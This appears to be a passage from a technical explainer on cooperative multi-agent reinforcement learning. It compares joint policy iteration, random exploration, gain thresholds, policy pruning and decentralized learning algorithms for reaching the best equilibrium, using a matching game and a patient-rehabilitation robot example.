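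The search is also very short because the agents stop at the first equilibrium they reach. Karelas and colleagues show that when each agent has K policies, the expected number of best-response paths with k turns is about 2K/k!, provided k is small compared with the square root of K. With 1,000 policies per agent, this is about 2.8 for six turns and 0.4 for seven, so even the longest path in a table of a million entries usually has only about six turns.

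Stopping early may lose little value in a random table. Collevecchio and colleagues prove that, for large K, even the worst equilibrium is almost certain to rank within roughly the top K · ln K of the K² entries. At K = 1,000, that is about the top 0.7%. In the matching game, however, the inferior equilibrium can be worth almost nothing even though it is the second-best entry in the table.

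## Methods for reaching the best equilibrium

Both agents have to change their policies together to leave an inferior equilibrium. A planner who knows the model and controls both agents can make such a change, so ordinary policy iteration finds the best pair of policies. Without a planner, the agents can explore at random, ignore small gains or choose from fewer policies, but each method works only in some games. Two learning algorithms provably reach the best pair, but both require agents that see the whole state and follow the prescribed rule.

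### Joint policy iteration

The planner treats the pair (a₀, a₁) as a single action. Starting from the inferior equilibrium of the matching game, it switches both actions in the first round and stops at a value of 20.

Joint planning compares every combination of actions, so with m agents that have s actions each, it compares sᵐ scores per state, while alternating improvement compares s × m. In the rehabilitation examples, two agents have two actions each, so both methods compare 4 scores per state.

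The difference matters in larger teams. In one of Bertsekas's examples, several spiders chase a fly on a grid, and each spider has up to five moves. Eight spiders have up to 390,625 joint moves but up to 40 individual ones. In sample computations with this kind of problem, a round of one-at-a-time improvement did about as well as a round of joint improvement.

Bertsekas also shows how to split a joint decision into steps without changing the problem. Agent 0 chooses first, and the pair (s, a₀) becomes an intermediate state in which Agent 1 chooses. Agent 1's policy must then specify a response to every action of Agent 0, including those Agent 0 doesn't currently use. In the matching game, for example, both agents might play 0 while Agent 1's policy responds to either action with 0.

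1. In the first round, Agent 1 changes its answer to action 1, because matching it scores 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and failing to match it scores 9. Agent 0 still plays 0.
2. In the second round, Agent 0 sees that action 1 now leads to 11 instead of 10, and switches.
3. The third evaluation gives a value of 20, and neither agent switches again.

Alternating improvement gets stuck because it leaves out these unused answers. Including them removes its computational advantage, because two agents with s actions each then need s + s² scores per state, slightly more than the s² that joint planning needs.

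Three common restrictions rule out joint planning or weaken it.

- Agents that learn separately have no model of the game and may not see each other's actions, so neither can score a joint change.
- If the agents have private states, they may be unable to follow the planner's optimal policy. The planner can instead evaluate every pair of policies that they are able to follow. That means 256 pairs in the rehabilitation examples, but about 10¹⁵ if each part of the state has five values.
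- A designer can program the robot but not the patient. A therapist could prescribe the patient's half of the best pair, but the plan works only if the patient follows it.

### Random actions for the robot

Su and colleagues propose a "less greedy" rule that keeps the two agents separate. The patient improves its policy as usual. Then, for each state, the robot picks a random action with probability 0.1 and the greedy action otherwise. The procedure repeats until it meets a convergence test or has run for 1,000 rounds.

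They tried the rule on one game, the one they print in full, where it moved from the inferior equilibrium to the best pair of policies after several rounds. They give no proof, and they don't report how many runs they did or define the convergence test. The listing evaluates the patient's policy by maximising over the robot's actions, which doesn't in general give the value of the current pair.

In the matching game, random actions can move the agents out of the worse equilibrium, but also out of the better one. Suppose both agents play 0, the worse equilibrium. Agent 1 explores with probability 0.1 and picks action 1 half of those times, so it plays 1 with probability 0.05. Agent 0 then responds with 1, and the agents have usually escaped by the end of that round. When both play 1, Agent 1 likewise switches to 0 with probability 0.05, and Agent 0 follows. In the long run, the agents spend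 47.5% of rounds at each equilibrium and 5% mismatched, so the average value of their policies is 14.25.

Reducing the exploration rate over time doesn't solve this. If the agents start at the inferior equilibrium and exploration eventually stops, they have at most an even chance of ending at the better one. The rule doesn't favour the better equilibrium because an agent switches to its best response regardless of how much it gains.

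In the printed game, too, the robot is as likely to leave the best equilibrium as it is to reach it from the other one. Its policies at the two equilibria differ in one action, so in each round it switches from either policy to the other with probability 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4%. The patient's exact best response then brings both agents to the new equilibrium.

The rule's success therefore depends on when it stops. If it stops after the first unchanged round, agents at the inferior equilibrium of the matching game stop there 95% of the time. If it waits for ten unchanged rounds, they still stop there about 60% of the time.

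Recording the best pair found so far would remove the risk of losing it. If the patient always finds an exact best response, the robot only has to try its half of the best pair once. But random exploration can take a long time to try it. When all four of the robot's actions have to differ from the greedy ones, the probability of trying it is 0.05⁴ per round, or about 1 in 160,000.

The robot could instead try each of its 16 policies, wait each time for the patient to find a best response, and record the value. It would then return to the policy with the highest value. This always finds the best pair, because that pair includes one of the 16 policies. However, a patient may need weeks to adapt to a new policy, and an imperfect response could make a good policy look bad.

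### A threshold for the patient

Under the threshold rule of Guo and colleagues, the patient ignores gains below η and therefore loses at most η/(1 − γ) while the robot's policy stays fixed.

1. Let V be the value when the patient stops, and V⋆ the value of an exact best response. In every state, the action that the best response would choose has a score below V(s) + η, since otherwise the patient would have switched.
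2. Let d be the largest value of V⋆(s) − V(s) over all states. If V⋆ replaces V as the estimate of future value, the score of that action rises by at most γd, and it becomes V⋆(s).
3. Therefore V⋆(s) − V(s) is at most η + γd in every state. In the state where the difference is d, this gives d ≤ η + γd, and so d ≤ η/(1 − γ).

This bound is tight because a patient who could gain just under η at every step would never switch, and would lose almost η/(1 − γ).

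The bound compares the patient's policy with the best response to the robot's current policy, so it covers only one column of the value table. The best pair may be in another column. At the inferior equilibrium of the matching game, the patient's loss against its current partner is 0, but the pair loses 10. Guo and colleagues note that an overall bound would have to cover every robot policy.

Even that isn't enough, because a threshold can create new stopping points. Consider a game with one state, γ = 0.9 and these rewards:

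| | Robot plays A | Robot plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient plays A** | 1 | 2 |
| **Patient plays B** | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Policy A is dominant for the patient, so without a threshold the agents always reach 20. Now suppose η is 0.02, the patient starts with B, and the robot starts with A. Switching to A would gain the patient only 0.01 per step, which is below the threshold, so the patient keeps B. The robot keeps A because it is the best response to B. They stop at 9.9 instead of 20, a loss of 10.1, even though the patient's loss against the robot's current policy is within the bound of 0.2. If the robot is instead the agent with a dominant policy, and there are no ties, the bound covers the whole loss because the robot always chooses the column that contains the best pair.

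The outcome can also be very sensitive to the threshold. In Guo and colleagues' example, the patient never changed its policy at thresholds above 0.000106, and the agents cycled at thresholds below about 0.00003. A useful threshold therefore had to lie between these two values, which differ by a factor of about 3.4. This range also depends on the scale of the rewards, which a designer may not know in advance.

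Their other rule, which compares the total gain from recent rounds with η, reached the best pair with η = 0.1. If the gains were about 0.0001 per round, as the other thresholds suggest, the patient would have needed more than 900 rounds before its first change. Guo and colleagues don't state how many past rounds the total covers. If agents use exact best responses, this rule can't free them from an inferior equilibrium, because no single change gives a gain there and the total stays at 0.

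Thresholds can be more useful when combined with exploration, which Su and colleagues allow. In the matching game, suppose Agent 0 switches only for a gain of at least 1.5. When Agent 1 tries action 1 at the inferior equilibrium, Agent 0 would gain 2 by following, so it switches. When Agent 1 tries action 0 at the best equilibrium, Agent 0 would gain only 1 by following, so it stays, and Agent 1 usually returns in the next round. In the long run, the agents play the best pair in about 95% of rounds.

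The printed game has the same helpful asymmetry. The patient gains 0.0085 per step by following the robot to the best pair, but only about 0.0001 by following it back. If the patient changes its policy only when its average reward rises by at least 0.001, it will follow the robot to the best pair and stay there.

In other games, an agent gains more by moving to the inferior equilibrium than by moving to the best one. Suppose the reward in the matching game is −10 when Agent 0 plays 1 and Agent 1 plays 0. Agent 0 then gains 11 by moving to the inferior equilibrium but still only 2 by moving to the best one, so any threshold that blocks the first move also blocks the second.

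### Fewer policies for the patient

Su and colleagues also reduce the number of policies, mainly so that the patient has fewer to switch between. One method limits what the patient's policy can depend on. A policy that uses only the private state must choose the same action for both values of the shared state, which leaves 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. Allowing only the shared state leaves 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Either restriction cuts the patient's policies from 16 to 4 and the number of policy pairs from 256 to 64.

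The best value falls from 9.99 to 9.81 if the patient uses only the private state, and to 9.05, a loss of 9.4%, if it uses only the shared state. Su and colleagues don't report whether the agents reach these values from every start. The restriction to the private state removes 0100, the patient's half of the best pair, and keeps 1100, its half of the inferior equilibrium. An equilibrium whose policies are still allowed remains an equilibrium, because the agents have fewer policies to switch to. With 0100 removed, the inferior equilibrium is the best available pair. A patient might reasonably accept a loss of 1.8% for a simpler routine, but the method doesn't help the agents reach 9.99.

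Su and colleagues offer two tests for whether a policy can ignore a state. The first checks whether even the best policy that uses the state has a low value. The second checks whether all policies that use the state have similar values. This test is unreliable, since those values could be similar and still be much higher than those of the remaining policies.

Another of their methods removes individual policies by value. The designer finds the highest value that a patient's policy can reach with any robot policy, and drops the patient's policy if this value is at or below a cut-off. Every deterministic equilibrium that remains is then worth more than the cut-off, a useful consequence that they don't mention. This is because an equilibrium is the largest entry in its row, and the designer has dropped every row whose largest entry is too low. In the matching game, a cut-off of 15 removes Agent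 0's action 0 and leaves only the best equilibrium. In the printed game, a cut-off of 9.9 removes policy 1100.

To apply the cut-off, the designer has to find the robot's best response to each of the patient's 16 policies. The best pair is the one with the highest of the 16 resulting values, so the designer finds it before pruning anything. Pruning can still help if the agents continue to adapt, because it stops them from settling on a pair below the cut-off.

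### Learning when agents see each other's actions

*Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) presents an algorithm called optimal adaptive learning and proves that it reaches a best equilibrium with probability 1 in any common-reward Markov game with finitely many states and actions. The paper describes it as the first algorithm to do so. Each agent sees the state, its own reward and, after each step, the actions of all agents. The agents don't need to know the game in advance, and the noise in their rewards can differ as long as the average rewards are the same.

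Each agent builds a "virtual game" for every state, in which a joint action has payoff 1 if it is optimal in that state and 0 otherwise. In the matching game, where the best value is 20, the joint actions have the following payoffs.

| Joint action | Score | Virtual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both play 0 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 0 |
| Actions differ | 0 + 18 = 18 | 0 |
| Both play 1 | 2 + 18 = 20 | 1 |

In the original game, an agent whose partner plays 0 loses by switching to 1. In the virtual game, it gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to keep playing 0. The agents choose between tied actions at random, and eventually both play 1. After that, an agent that remembers its partner playing 1 has a reason to play 1 too.

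The agents choose their actions by a method called biased adaptive play.

1. Each agent remembers a fixed number of recent joint actions in the current state and draws a random sample of them.
2. It works out which of its own actions has the highest virtual payoff against the partner's actions in the sample, and breaks ties at random.
3. There is one exception. If the sample contains an optimal joint action, and the partner's actions in the sample all fit a single optimal joint action, the agent repeats its own part of the most recent optimal one.

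The exception matters if an optimal pair involves ties. In the earlier game, where the agents earn 0 if both play action 1 and earn 1 otherwise, random tie-breaking could make both switch from action 0 to action 1. Under the exception, both repeat action 0.

The agents also have to learn which joint actions are optimal. They estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from experience, and count a joint action as optimal if its estimated score is within a tolerance of the highest one. This tolerance must shrink to zero, or the agents would continue to count some inferior actions as optimal. It must also shrink more slowly than the estimation errors, or noise could keep excluding optimal actions.

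The proof also requires that the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often while exploring less and less, and that their memory is long enough relative to the sample. It doesn't establish how long learning takes.

In effect, every agent solves the planner's problem for itself, and adaptive play ensures that the agents choose the same solution. Each agent therefore still has to store estimates for every joint action, which is the main drawback of joint planning. If the agents knew the game exactly, they could agree in advance to use the first optimal pair in some fixed order. Wang and Sandholm point out that this convention can fail for learners, because their separate noisy estimates may never be tied.

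### Learning from one's own rewards

Agents that can't see each other's actions have a harder problem, because a bad reward may be due to the partner experimenting. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, review some earlier solutions. In distributed Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate for an action after a good result and ignores bad ones. In the matching game, it would learn that action 1 can earn 2 and action 0 only 1. This method provably reaches the best pair when rewards and transitions are deterministic. With random rewards, it can overrate an action that usually earns 0 but once earned 100, because the estimate never comes back down.

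Another method, safe experimentation dynamics, applies to games with one state. Each agent keeps a baseline action, occasionally tries another, and adopts it only if the reward is higher than the best so far. In the matching game, agents can leave the inferior equilibrium only by trying action 1 at the same step. Once they have earned 2, no experiment can earn more, so they keep the best pair. Su and colleagues' rule lacks this asymmetry between good and bad pairs.

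Yongacoglu and colleagues extend the idea to games with many states, where an agent can't judge a policy from a single reward. Their algorithm divides time into long phases. They use costs, but in terms of rewards, each agent does the following:

1. During a phase, it follows one baseline policy, tries a random action now and then, and uses Q-learning to estimate the values of its own actions.
2. At the end of the phase, it adds up the estimated values of its baseline policy over all states. The sum is its score.
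3. It compares this score with the best score from a fixed number of recent phases, less a small tolerance.
4. If the score is high enough, the agent picks a random policy with a very small probability e. Otherwise it keeps a policy that is already a best response, or moves to one after a random delay. The delay stops the agents from swapping mismatched actions forever.
5. If the score is too low, it picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ.

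The partner's baseline policy stays fixed during a phase, so the agent applies Q-learning to an ordinary Markov decision process. It discards its estimates between phases and starts again.

To see why this works, suppose first that the agents always know whether their pair is the best one. They leave the best pair only if at least one of them explores, which happens with probability at most 2e. From any other pair, both pick their halves of the best pair with probability at least (κ/N)², where N is the number of policies per agent. In the long run, departures and arrivals must balance, so the share of phases at the best pair is at least

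(κ/N)² / ((κ/N)² + 2e).

In the matching game with κ = 0.5 and e = 0.001, this share is about 97%. For any κ, it approaches 100% as e approaches 0.

Real agents have only their scores to judge whether they have reached the best pair. With a common reward, the best pair has a higher true score than every inferior pair, so the agents can compare their current scores with past ones. They forget old scores because an estimate is sometimes too high by chance, and if they remembered it permanently, they would be dissatisfied even at the best pair. But they may also forget the best pair and become satisfied with an inferior one, so they have to keep exploring a little even when their scores are good.

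According to the theorem, the designer can make the long-run probability of playing a best pair as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough e, long enough phases and a long enough memory for scores. Some sequence of joint actions must also lead from each state to every other, which is a weaker condition than irreducibility under every pair of policies. The required values depend on the game, which the agents don't know. The agents also never settle permanently, because they continue to explore.

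Agents can settle permanently if the designer sets a fixed target score that only the best pairs reach, and if satisfied agents explore less and less. With long enough phases, they then converge to a best pair with probability 1. In the matching game, a target of 15 would work, but with a target of 9 the agents could stop at either deterministic equilibrium, because both meet it.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested their algorithms on a game with two states, two actions per agent and a discount factor of 0.8. In the high-cost state, the agents can accept a cost of 10 and probably stay there, or coordinate on a choice that has a cost of 13 and probably leads to the low-cost state. The game has one best pair and three inferior deterministic equilibria. With e = 0.001, the agents played the best pair in more than 90% of phases under all four settings tested. For one of those settings, the formula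 above guarantees only 24%. The agents did much better than this, probably because they also use best responses.

Each phase in these tests lasted between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, more than any patient could complete. A larger game would also need many more phases. If the patient and the robot both saw the whole state in the rehabilitation examples, purely random search would need 65,536 phases on average to find a single best pair. At 5,000 steps each, this is over 300 million steps. Best responses would shorten the search, but the patient would still have to try random policies, and experts may have to approve each one.

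Both guarantees also assume that the agents see the whole state. Yongacoglu and colleagues leave for future research the case where each agent sees only local information. This assumption is more realistic in a hospital, where equipment can make nearly all of the state visible. If the designer also has a model of the patient, joint policy iteration is possible too, and it finds the best pair of policies before the first exercise begins.
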